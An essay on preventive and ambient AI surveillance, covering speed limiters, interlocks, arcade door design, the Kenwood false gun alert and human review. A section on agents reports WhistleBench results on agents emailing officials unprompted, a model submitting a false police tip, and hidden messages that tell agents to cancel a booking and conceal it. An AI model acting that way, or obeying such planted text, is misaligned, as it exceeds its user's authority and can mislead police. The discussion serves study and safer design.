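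Hartzog and colleagues propose keeping some inefficiency in the process. If a machine takes over one step, people should keep their discretion in another. In Modesto, California, a police officer reviewed each case from the red-light cameras and rejected about 20% of them. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) makes the related argument that highly accurate digital searches endanger society because they detect crime too well. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge, however, that officers can use their discretion to single out minorities.

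Reviewing cases afterward works for tickets, but it can't help someone a lock has already stopped. A device that physically prevents a behavior therefore has to be built to allow exceptions.

### Whether anyone has a right to break the rule

Rich notes that American courts recognize no right to commit a crime. Some lawyers still look for a "right to violate the law" that would limit preventive technology even when the rule is good and the device accurate. The idea is more persuasive as a right of people who obey the law. In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that police license plate readers interfere even with the rights of drivers whose plates produce no match. It said that people in a free society should generally be able to travel without having to account for their honesty. That is a good objection to checking everyone in order to stop a few, but it does not give offenders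 a right to break the law.

The reply, based on the harm principle, is that nobody has a right to endanger others. Florence School of Regulation's *Speed and Speed Management in Road Safety Policy* (2020) puts the crash risk of people who drive well above the limit, or too fast for the conditions, at 12.8 times that of non-speeders. Cyclists and pedestrians bear much of that risk and gain nothing from the speed. If the state may punish speeding because it is dangerous, it is hard to see why drivers should be entitled to keep the ability to speed.

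It seems fair to ask drivers to accept the small extra risk a speed limiter might create, for instance when they need to accelerate to finish overtaking, in exchange for a larger reduction in the risk they impose on others. They still have many moral choices to make, such as how closely to follow a cyclist and whether to look at their phones. Accepting a limiter also doesn't commit anyone to accepting every other device, since each one needs its own evidence that the behavior it prevents causes serious harm.

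The argument for physically preventing behavior seems right for speeding, which a car can measure. It is much weaker for "loitering" or "aggression", because the software has to guess what a person is doing and will block people who endanger nobody. It also doesn't account for drivers whose speeding the law may excuse, such as one with a dying passenger.

### Intelligent speed assistance

A car with intelligent speed assistance works out the local speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it:

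1. A camera reads road signs, and a satellite receiver finds the car's position on a digital map of speed limits.
2. Software combines the two and chooses a limit when they disagree.
3. It compares that limit with the car's speed.
4. If the car is too fast, an advisory system warns the driver. An intervening system makes the accelerator push back or reduces engine power, so that pressing the pedal no longer adds speed.

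European Union law has required speed assistance in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer can choose a warning sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or automatic speed control. The requirement is closer to a prompt than to prevention, because with any of these systems the driver must be able to go faster by pressing the accelerator, and to switch the system off until the next start.

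Letting drivers override intelligent speed assistance is partly a concession to public opinion. Edinburgh Napier University's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024) reports that stakeholders saw the override as important for public acceptance. Even people who favored an intervening system often thought drivers would find it less acceptable than an advisory one, and half of them thought introducing an advisory version first could build trust.

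The British ISA-UK project tested a system that intervened to prevent speeding but that drivers could override. About 80 people each drove an equipped car for six months, with the system on only for the middle four. In *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver?* (2012), Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten report that it reduced excessive speeding. However, drivers tended to override it on the roads where they needed it most, and those who stood to benefit most were the most likely to override it.

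Carsten and colleagues used the project's data to predict what would happen if every vehicle in Britain had such a system.

| System | Predicted fall in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Advisory | About 3% |
| Intervening, with an override | About 12% |
| Intervening, without an override | About 29% |

These figures come from a model that converts changes in speed into crashes, because 80 drivers have too few crashes to measure the effect directly. If the figures are roughly right, an override that drivers can use whenever they like eliminates more than half of the benefit. That is a large loss to accept for the few trips on which somebody needs to speed, so it is worth looking for an override that people will use less casually.

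In 2022, New York City fitted speed limiters to 50 of its own vehicles. Drivers could lift the limit for 15 seconds by pressing a button. In early results covering 133,000 miles, the vehicles stayed within the set speeds 99% of the time, and hard braking fell by 36%. City employees in monitored vehicles have more reason to drive carefully than a commuter who is late for work, so these results probably overstate how well the limiters would work for the public.

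American lawmakers have mostly reserved speed limiters for drivers with a record of dangerous speeding. A Virginia law passed in 2025 and effective from July 2026 lets judges order one for people convicted of driving at more than 100 miles per hour. Washington State passed a similar law that takes effect in 2029, and the District of Columbia has adopted one too. In Rich's terms, these limiters are ordinary penalties because they follow a finding against a particular driver. That makes a strict limiter easier to justify than one in every car.

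### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The driver blows into a handset, where a fuel cell produces an electric current that rises with the amount of alcohol. If the reading is below a preset level, often 0.02% in the United States, the starter works. The device asks for more samples during the trip to catch a drunk driver who had a sober friend start the car. If the driver fails or misses a test, the device records it and may sound the horn, but it doesn't cut the engine, because a car that stalls in fast traffic could kill people. A service center later downloads the record for the court or licensing agency.

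EU law requires new cars to have a standard connection for an interlock, but not the interlock itself. In 2021 the US Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require new cars to have technology that passively detects impaired drivers, without a breath tube, and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA asked the public for evidence in January 2024, then missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

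The agency has reason to worry about a backlash. In the 1970s it briefly required that new cars not start until the driver had fastened the seat belt. Drivers complained of "Big Brotherism", and Congress banned the requirement. That rule was harder to defend than one against drunk driving, because seat belts mainly protect the people who wear them.

Blocking sober drivers by mistake could cause a similar revolt. Suppose Americans start their cars 500 million times a day, and the technology wrongly blocks one sober driver in 100,000. Then 5,000 sober people a day would be unable to drive, some of them in places where spending a winter night would be dangerous.

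The interlock trials are better than most evidence on ambient systems, though they cover only convicted drivers. In a Maryland trial published in 1999, Kenneth Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 1,387 people with several alcohol offenses, all eligible to get their licenses back, to an interlock program or to the usual conditions. The program reduced the risk of another alcohol-related traffic violation in the first year by about 65%.

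Evidence is mixed on whether the benefit lasts after the device is removed. A Cochrane review by Charlene Willis and colleagues (2004), which combined that trial with 13 non-randomized ones, found no evidence that it does. But in a later Maryland trial that randomly assigned 1,927 repeat offenders, William Rauch and colleagues (2011) estimated that the risk of a new violation was 36% lower during the two-year program and 26% lower in the two years afterward.

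Treatment may help explain when the benefit lasts. In *Mandating treatment based on interlock performance* (2016), Robert Voas and colleagues studied Florida offenders who had to enter treatment after repeatedly failing the interlock's breath test. After the interlocks were removed, these offenders reoffended 32% less than similar offenders who didn't have to enter treatment. The study wasn't randomized, but the result makes sense because an interlock keeps people from driving drunk but doesn't address their drinking. Rich feared that prevention would teach people less than punishment does. He also thought it might strengthen the norm against the act, because people would come to see it as something nobody does. The interlock results give little support to the idea that prevention strengthens the norm, at least among people who have already broken it several times.

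### Four ways to build a block

Designers can give people more or less power to get past a block.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Nobody on the spot can lift it | It traps people in an emergency or after a false detection |
| Emergency override | A marked handle or button lifts it at once | People with no emergency use it too |
| Delay | It lifts after a fixed wait | The wait can be too long for someone in danger |
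| Logged override | Anyone can lift it, but the system records who or when | Fear of the record can deter people with a good reason |

Rich is wary of emergency overrides in cars that won't start for drunk drivers. One version would let the driver start the car but alert the police. A sober driver would then face an awkward roadside check, a drunk driver would be in poor condition to judge whether the emergency was real, and the police would have to respond every time. Rich also suggests that having no override could do some good, because a man whose wife is about to give birth might stay sober if he knew his car would not start otherwise.

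That last argument depends on people seeing the emergency coming. An expectant father can plan ahead, but a visitor leaving a shopping arcade doesn't expect to be attacked. Misusing an override on the arcade's stairs also does less harm than misusing one in a car, because the visitor only reaches some closed shops, while a drunk driver may kill somebody.

Logging overrides can discourage casual use without stopping anyone, and the operator can use the log to see when a rule is causing trouble. If delivery drivers lift the same barrier every morning, the barrier is probably in the wrong place. But the operator shouldn't treat the log as a list of culprits. As Rich observes, once people know that a block exists, trying to get past it no longer shows a guilty intention, because an innocent person may rely on the device to stop anything that isn't allowed. Someone who rattles a door after closing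 may just be checking whether it is open. For most purposes, the operator needs to record only the time and place of an override, not the person's face.

### The arcade's doors

A building's owner may keep visitors off the upper floor after ten. The simplest way is a lock that closes on a schedule and opens with a staff badge. This requires no judgment about people, so a cleaner can't be mistaken for an intruder. A door that locks when a camera detects someone approaching costs more and is more prone to error, so the owner should have a good reason for using one.

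The lock should prevent people from entering but not from leaving. Someone who is still upstairs at ten must be able to push the door open and leave, even if the software has labeled him a trespasser, since the operator wants him to leave anyway.

British fire safety law requires that people can open emergency doors easily and immediately. The Life Safety Code, a model code that many American authorities adopt, lets some buildings use exits that open about 15 seconds after someone pushes, with an alarm and a sign explaining the wait. Those doors must release at once if the fire alarm or sprinklers go off or the power fails. The arcade's doors should release under the same conditions, without waiting for its cameras to recognize a fire, since smoke can hide the flames and the people.

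A delayed exit can legally stay locked for 15 seconds after someone pushes it, unless a fire alarm releases it. A woman running from an attacker would have to wait, and a man running at four meters per second covers 60 meters in that time, so the delay could let him reach her. The arcade's operator may want the delay to catch shoplifters, but recovering stolen goods doesn't justify that risk. The exits should open at the first push at all hours.

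A woman fleeing an attacker may run upstairs because the stairs are closer, and a hard block on the door would trap her on the landing. An emergency button beside the door should open it immediately, sound an alarm and show the guard the camera picture. If 60 people a year press it for no good reason and each false call takes a guard five minutes, that adds up to five hours a year. This is worthwhile even if someone really needs the door only once in ten years. The attacker can press the same button, so it can't guarantee her safety.

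If two men were fighting outside a shop in an arcade and Verkada's automatic locking included the arcade's exits, an alarm about the fight would shut forty shoppers in with the men. The operator should leave automatic locking off for every door that people use to get out.

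## Calling guards or police

Unlocked exits let shoppers get away from a fight in the arcade, but the man who is losing the fight needs someone to come to him. That person can pull two men apart, give first aid, ask a question, or see at once that nothing is wrong.

Guards or police who respond to an alert may use force. A sign, a voice or a locked door acts on the observed person directly, but a call for help passes a claim about that person to guards or police, who may be armed and who rarely see the picture that set off the alert. The claim can sound more certain each time it is passed on, even if nobody lies. Suppose the software gives a score of 0.6 to a picture of a man holding something dark. The guard who gets the alert phones the police about "a possible gun", the dispatcher sends a patrol car to look for a man with a gun, and the officers arrive believing that he has one.

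Responding too slowly can also do harm. Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward* describes the theft of crown jewels from the Louvre in October 2025. The museum's cameras recorded the theft, but the control room had too few screens to show every feed at once, and the guards took up to eight minutes to switch to the right one. Police arrived 30 seconds after the thieves had fled. Some companies that sell AI security products said their software could have stopped the theft. They have an interest in saying so, but the French official in charge of the inspection also thought a slightly faster alert and a window that took longer to break would have been enough to prevent it.

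### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, eating Doritos after football practice. The school's cameras feed gun-detection software from Omnilert. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's staff review an alert before passing it to the school district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the district's timeline.

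| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police look at the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

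Police drew their guns on Allen, then handcuffed and searched him. By the time they arrived, the cancellation was 17 minutes old.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened a link in a text, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after hearing that the police had cleared the school grounds.

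Under the district's rules, only its safety department could confirm or cancel an alert. Everyone else received alerts "for awareness purposes". But a principal who sees a picture of a possible gun outside the school is likely to act on it. The rules can't have been very clear, because the district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol and later issued a clarification, The Banner reported at the time. The inspector general was told that principals had received training, but could not verify this because nobody produced attendance records.

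The system monitors 9,500 cameras according to the inspector general, although the district says "over 7,000". It has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required calling the police. An unchecked alert was therefore very weak evidence of danger, and an alert that three people had checked and canceled was even weaker. The report that led the police to respond included none of this uncertainty.

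Accounts differ on what caused the software's error. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

The inspector general also found that the system "did not show any bias", because it considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. The finding doesn't cover the principal's decision, and it doesn't rule out bias in the software, which can make more mistakes about dark-skinned people without receiving their race. Because a single incident can't show whether there is a pattern, the district could compare false alerts between groups of students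 and between schools.

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group that helps represent them, summarizes the complaint on its *Omnilert Litigation* page. The complaint alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four boys, that Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the alert without catching the error, and that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has ruled on these claims.

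### What human review needs

Three people judged the Kenwood alert correctly within two minutes, so a fourth reviewer would not have helped. Their decision failed because other people could act without it.

Every additional recipient is another person who can miss a cancellation. If the district had sent 5,000 alerts to 15 people each, there would have been 75,000 chances for someone to call the police about an alert that a colleague had already dismissed. Even at a rate of one mistake per 50,000 chances, this would have happened once or twice. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts. A stricter rule would be better: one person on duty decides whether to pass an alert to the police, and everyone else hears about it only after that decision.

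Fewer than 1% of the alerts needed the police, and a school that locked its doors for all of them would soon stop taking them seriously. But in a real shooting, a two-minute review would leave the principal two minutes less to lock the doors. The principal could still receive alerts immediately if each one were clearly marked as unreviewed and listed whom to call. Anyone who sees a gun with their own eyes should call the police without asking a reviewer.

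A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert and anyone they told. If the complaint is right about the screenshot, the screenshot explains part of the failure, because it would keep showing a threat after someone canceled the alert. A link to a page with the alert's current status would show the cancellation. The Lawyers' Committee makes proposals that are sensible whatever the court decides. It recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. It also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

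The officers should also get the picture and be told how sure anyone is about it. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows police response to false AI generated gun scare* describes officers gathering around the alert image after the search, when several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon. They already knew that Allen had no gun, which made it easier to recognize a bag. But the safety officials had dismissed the same alert at 7:06 without knowing that. The police department said its officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". Even if that is true, they could have been given much better information.

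### When people trust the alert too much

Human review also fails if the reviewer simply agrees with the software. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that research on automation bias distinguishes. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when a guard in the arcade sends police after a man with an umbrella. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the guard ignores a fight on a screen that shows no alert.

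The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favorable attitude towards AI. If a guard can confirm an alert with one click but has to fill in a form to dismiss it, the operator should expect the guard to confirm too many alerts.

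Better software can make people check less carefully. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made significantly more errors from not checking carefully when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The arcade's fight detector is almost always wrong, so the guards are more likely to start dismissing its alerts without looking than to trust it too much. If a later version is right 95% of the time, they may start confirming alerts without looking.

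*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Among experts doing tasks that matched their real work, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. That is consistent with how quickly the Kenwood safety officials dismissed the alert, but it is less reassuring about a new guard. It is also unclear whether time pressure worsens the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that some studies found people relied more on automation under time pressure, while others found they relied on it less.

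One way to reduce over-reliance, listed in *Trusting the Tool*, is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. The arcade's console could show the guard an unlabeled clip and ask what is happening, then reveal that the software had flagged a gun. This would take only a few seconds. It would not remove the bias completely, because the guard would know that the clip appeared for a reason.

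*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires the people overseeing certain AI systems to stay aware that they may rely on the output too much. Awareness alone seems a weak safeguard for someone looking at the fortieth alert of a shift. The same work distinguishes between people who approve each decision, people who monitor the system and step in when necessary, and people who only review its overall performance. It recommends individual approval where the stakes are high or the people affected are vulnerable. A call that may bring armed officers clearly needs individual approval.

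### AI agents that contact the authorities

Models gave inconsistent advice when researchers asked them whether to call the police. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email and web forms, could bypass the guard and send a report to the police without being asked.

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied how often agents disclose suspected misconduct to outsiders without the user's instruction or knowledge, and what makes them more likely to do it. Their test suite, WhistleBench, gives an agent a task along with staged evidence of wrongdoing. It counts a whistleblowing attempt if the agent sends an unapproved email to a government official, a media contact or an internal authority, or saves incriminating correspondence somewhere it has no permission to use.

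Rates of whistleblowing varied widely between model families. They fell when tasks were more complex and when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. They rose substantially when the agent was told to act morally, so an operator could make its system report people more often by adding a well-meant sentence about ethics to the instructions. However, WhistleBench's definition of whistleblowing is broad. It includes emails to a company's own compliance office, which are much less serious than emails to the police, so a high rate would not mean that an agent often calls the authorities.

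*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should be able to report wrongdoing, and that in some contexts they have a duty to. Its main reason is that companies know far more about what their devices do than users can find out. It gives the example of software that asks website visitors for consent to collect their data. Studies have found that some sites collect it without consent. An agent that noticed this could first tell the company, then an auditor if nothing changed, and finally the users and regulators.

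They reject what they call "random snitching" and propose a formal procedure. For the procedure to protect a report as whistleblowing, it must disclose something the agent would normally have to keep secret, and it must concern the company that makes or runs the agent. The report must also meet these conditions:

1. The agent had privileged access to the information.
2. The report makes a non-trivial allegation of wrongdoing.
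3. Reliable evidence does not contradict the allegation, and it is internally consistent.
4. The report goes through an authorized channel. It starts with internal compliance, and moves on to an independent auditor or regulator only if the matter is urgent or the company fails to act.

The procedure then hides the reporter's identity behind a pseudonym and opens an investigation.

This procedure doesn't cover reports about the people an agent serves. Slavkovik and colleagues treat such reports as possible exceptions to confidentiality. They discuss a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house that calls the police about marijuana smoke from a teenager's room. They say the device's duty is unclear in both cases, but they personally favor very strong privacy at home.

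Their argument therefore barely supports a camera that reports shoppers, but it gives much more support to an agent that reports the arcade's operator. Suppose guards have been deleting clips that show them hitting a homeless man. Other staff may know but fear for their jobs, and an agent that manages the recordings could alert an outside auditor. That seems worth allowing, as long as a person investigates before anyone faces consequences. The main practical risks are false reports and, as Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge, attackers who use the reporting channel to extract confidential information.

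An incident in Philadelphia shows how easily an agent with access to the open web can send false information to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never forwarded to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

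Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. That may be true of this tip, but largely because it was labeled as spam. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time, given a grieving family false hope or made an innocent person a suspect.

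The incident raises the worry that an agent can make a false claim to the police without having seen anything. This is a more basic problem than failed whistleblowing, because the model was not trying to expose wrongdoing. Slavkovik and colleagues want protections against false reports, but the procedure they sketch would probably have missed this one. It screens disclosures that break a duty of secrecy, and an invented tip reveals no secret. The simplest protection is to give an agent no way to contact the police.

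An agent also needs clear instructions about what to report to its own operator. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on four models simulated tasks such as checking a reservation. Some of the pages the agents read contained a harmful message to another AI, such as an instruction to cancel the reservation and conceal the change. When the message was in plain text, the agents told their user about a message meant for another AI in only 16 of 128 runs. When the researchers added one sentence asking for such reports, the agents made them in 127 of 128 runs. With the same instruction but a message disguised by a simple cipher, they reported it in only 70 of 128. Operators should therefore ask explicitly for the reports they want, and shouldn't assume that silence means nothing happened.

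If an agent sends a false report, the operator will probably be held responsible. Lawyers told Security Management that courts can treat an AI agent much like a person acting on a company's behalf. Air Canada argued that its customer service chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to honor a refund the chatbot had offered.

### Whom the arcade should call

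The arcade should have one duty guard who reviews alerts, and a named deputy who takes over if the guard doesn't respond within 20 seconds.

| What the software flags | Who comes | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| A fight | Guards, and the police if the guards can't stop it safely or someone has a weapon | The duty guard, from the clip |
| A possible gun | The police, unless the guard can rule out a gun | The duty guard, from the clip |
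| A person lying still | The nearest guard at once, and an ambulance if the person doesn't respond | The guard who goes there |
| A person inside after closing | A guard | The guard, by asking |
| Smoking in the main hall | A guard, if one is already nearby | The guard, by looking |
| Teenagers sitting on the steps | Nobody | |

The fight detector produces about 200 false alerts a day and the arcade has one fight a week, so calling the police automatically would bring them there about 1,400 times without cause for every real fight. If the duty guard checks each clip instead and needs ten seconds to do it, the false alerts take up a little over half an hour a day. That is a reasonable use of the guard's time if it means reaching a beating quickly, though the operator should still look for a better detector.

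A guard does not need to check the clip before going to a person who is lying still, because a mistake means only a short walk and a polite question. If the person is asleep, the guard should ask whether they are all right and then leave them alone. If a shopper at the scene has already called an ambulance, it should not have to wait for the guard.

Sending a guard can be milder than using the loudspeaker, because a guard can look before speaking and walk past if the supposed cigarette is a pen. Checking all 39 daily smoking alerts at three minutes each would take almost two hours, which is too long to spend on a few cigarettes. The system should therefore send only a guard who is already nearby, and it should never call the police about smoking.

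The possible gun is the hardest case, because both a missed gun and a mistaken armed response could kill someone. A guard who can't rule out a gun should call the police and explain what is uncertain. The guard could say, "A camera flagged a man by the north door at 9:14. I've looked at the picture and he's holding something dark, but I can't tell what it is. Nobody has reported a threat." The guard should also send the picture and stay on the line to tell the dispatcher immediately if the object turns out to be an umbrella.

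Any AI agent in the system should be able to alert only the duty guard and the deputy. The operator could add one channel to an outside auditor for evidence against the operator or its staff. The agent should have no phone line, email account or web browser that would let it contact the police.

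## Writing down when the system must hold back

The arcade's operator has now decided that the signs may light up for smokers, the exits stay unlocked, and a guard looks at every clip of a possible fight. A new manager could reverse these decisions by changing a few settings, and visitors would have no way to tell. The operator should therefore write a restraint specification, a testable statement of when the system may respond, how far it may go, and when it must stay silent.

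With a good specification, someone who has never visited the arcade could watch a clip, read one page and work out what the system should have done. Most company policies on cameras can't be tested, because nobody can check a promise to use AI responsibly.

### The fields

| Field | What the operator writes |
|---|---|
| Behavior | An act that people can see, with the place and hours. The system stays silent about everything else |
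| Rule-setter and reason | Who made the rule, and whom or what it protects |
| Responses allowed | Every permitted response, up to the strongest |
| Required precision | The share of alerts that must be correct before the system may use each response |
| Waiting time and repeats | How long the behavior must last, and how often the system may respond |
| Exemptions | Who may do it anyway, and how the system or a guard can tell |
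| Override | Who can stop a response on the spot, and how |
| Notice | What people can read before the system responds to them |
| Appeal | Who hears complaints, how quickly, and with what power to change the rule |
| Data retention | What the operator keeps, and for how long |
| Expiry date | When the rule ends unless the rule-setter renews it |

The operator should list every permitted response instead of naming only the strongest, because the response ladder is just a rough guide to severity. A guard's visit ranks above a public correction, but permission to send a guard shouldn't include permission to scold people over a loudspeaker first.

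When a rule has an expiry date, whoever set it has to justify it again to keep it. The rule may still be extended, as French politicians have sought to do with their country's camera experiment, to 2030. But they had to ask for the extension in public, whereas a setting with no end date can stay on because everyone forgot about it.

### The arcade's three rules

The waiting times, retention periods and expiry dates below are examples.

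| Field | Smoking | Loitering | Fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Holding a lit cigarette, cigar or pipe in the main hall | Being inside more than 15 minutes after the arcade closes at ten | Hitting, kicking or choking another person, anywhere and at any hour |
| Rule-setter and reason | The legislature, to protect others from smoke | The owner, so that guards can lock up without leaving anyone inside | The legislature, which bans assault, to protect the victim |
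| Responses allowed | All no-smoking signs in the hall light up for one minute. A guard who is already nearby may come | An automated message, then a guard who asks why the person is there | The duty guard sees the clip, then sends guards. The guard calls the police if guards can't stop the fight safely or someone has a weapon |
| Required precision | 40% for the signs. The guard looks before speaking | 25% for the message and for the guard's visit | None for showing the clip, up to 300 clips a day. The duty guard must confirm a fight before sending anyone |
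| Waiting time and repeats | Five seconds. At most six times an hour | Messages at 10:15 and 10:20, then one visit | No wait. The deputy gets the clip after 20 seconds. One alert per fight, and another if it resumes |
| Exemptions | None | Staff at work, and anyone who is ill, in danger or sheltering from severe cold | Play and martial arts displays, as judged by the duty guard |
| Override | Any guard can turn the signs off for the day | Staff can silence the message with a badge, and the guard can let someone stay | The duty guard can cancel, and the cancellation reaches everyone who got the alert |
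| Notice | Entrance signs give the law and explain that cameras trigger the lights | Entrance signs give the closing time, and an announcement comes ten minutes before it | Entrance signs explain that software looks for violence and a guard checks |
| Appeal | The duty manager can switch the signs off at once and replies within a week | The guard on the spot, then the duty manager within a week | The duty manager reviews the clip within a day, then an outside reviewer does |
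| Data retention | Only the time, except during announced tests, when clips last seven days | Clips for seven days | Dismissed clips for seven days and confirmed ones for 30, longer if there is a complaint or court case |
| Expiry date | After six months | After a year | After a year, with a warning to the operator one month before |

The loitering rule does not cover people who sit, stand or wait while the arcade is open. The fountain steps have no entry because the rule for them failed the legitimacy test, so the system must ignore the teenagers.

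The 40% threshold for the signs comes from the earlier formula, assuming that the signs stop 5% of smokers and that a false alert does a tenth of the harm of an announcement. The software's overall precision is 48.7%, which is above the threshold. Its precision for visitors with a tremor is below that, but the signs don't single them out. The software detects 19 real smokers a day, so the operator would need about four months to detect a five-point effect. The rule therefore lasts long enough for a proper trial, but not much longer.

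The fight detector would fail any ordinary precision requirement, but showing a clip to the duty guard does nothing to the people in it.

### The decision procedure

Someone at the arcade, or a program, proposes a response to an event. The procedure below checks the proposal against the specification.

```
decide(event, response):
    rule = entry for this behavior, place and time

    if there is no rule:                         return "do nothing"
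    if the rule has expired:                     return "do nothing"
    if its notice is not on display:             return "do nothing"
    if someone has used its override:            return "do nothing"
    if the rule does not allow this response:    return "do nothing"

    limits = the rule's limits for this response

    if measured precision < required precision:  return "do nothing"
    if the behavior has not lasted long enough:  return "do nothing"
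    if the response has reached its maximum:     return "do nothing"
    if a known exemption applies:                return "do nothing"
    if a guard must confirm and has not:         return "do nothing"

    return response
```

A missing value counts as a failed condition. If nobody has measured the precision of a smoking alert, for example, the signs stay dark.

If the fighting rule lapsed because a manager forgot to renew it, the software would stop showing fights to the duty guard, and a victim might wait longer for help. The operator therefore gets a warning a month before the rule is due to lapse. The system should also tell the duty guard whenever a failed condition has switched off the whole rule, so that the guards know to watch the screens themselves. The procedure restrains only the system, so a guard who sees a fight can act without consulting it.

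### Fixed rules and language models

In 1958 the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but hadn't fallen asleep yet. Read literally, the law covers only the passenger, who is surely not the person its drafters had in mind.

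A camera that detects sleeping people would repeat this mistake every night. An operator could instead ask a language model to flag "people who are using the station as a bedroom", and a good model would probably tell the two men apart. (Whether anyone should wake the man with the blanket is another matter.)

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a precise rule takes more work to write, while a general standard takes more work each time somebody applies it. Precise rules therefore make more sense for situations that come up often, such as smoking in the arcade, which happens 20 times a day in much the same way. Language models weaken this argument because they can apply a general standard with little work, even to 20,000 visitors a day. Their main drawback is that people can't easily predict their decisions.

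Fixed rules work badly in cases nobody foresaw. If a child climbs over the railing on the upper floor, a system with only the three rules above does nothing. A model with a general instruction to look for danger might raise the alarm in time.

A visitor who reads a fixed rule before she walks in can predict how the system will treat her better than one who reads a general instruction to a model. Models disagreed about the same home-camera videos, and a single instruction to act morally made agents report people more often. People can also influence a model that is observing them, for example with a message on a T-shirt, which a timer couldn't read. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI showed that one of the company's image models would identify an apple as an iPod if the apple was labeled "iPod" on a piece of paper.

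An operator can combine a written rule with the model's judgment by having the rule set the upper limit on what the system does. The model may choose any response on the rule's list, or none, but it can't add a response or skip a condition. It can leave the signs dark if it identifies the "cigarette" as a pen, but it can't call the police even if it classifies a smoker as dangerous. If the model made the worst possible choice every time, the signs would light up at most six times an hour.

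The limit has to be in ordinary program code that runs after the model answers. An instruction to the model such as "never call the police" is not a fixed limit, because the model has to interpret it.

Under this arrangement, the system would still do nothing about the child on the railing. The operator could add a fourth entry for "possible danger to life". This would let the model show the duty guard up to 20 clips a day but take no other action. The guard could run upstairs or dismiss the clip. Without the daily limit, the entry could come to cover anyone who looks out of place.

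### What European law forbids

A written rule can also be illegal. The European Union's AI Act has banned several AI practices since February 2025, including some kinds of manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's turnover. The bans are worded narrowly enough to exclude most of the ambient systems they seem to cover.

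The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the prohibitions mean. The examples below apply the wording to the arcade, except for those about cashiers and robbery, which are close to the Commission's own.

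| Ban | Words that limit its scope | Probably banned | Probably not banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | "causing or reasonably likely to cause significant harm" | Hidden sounds that drive a homeless man out into dangerous cold | Music and dim lights that make teenagers leave the fountain steps |
| Social scoring | "over a certain period of time" | Months of smoking records that lead guards to turn a man away from a job fair | One alert about one cigarette |
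| Emotion recognition | "in the areas of workplace and education institutions" | Cameras that judge whether cashiers are happy | Cameras that look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery |

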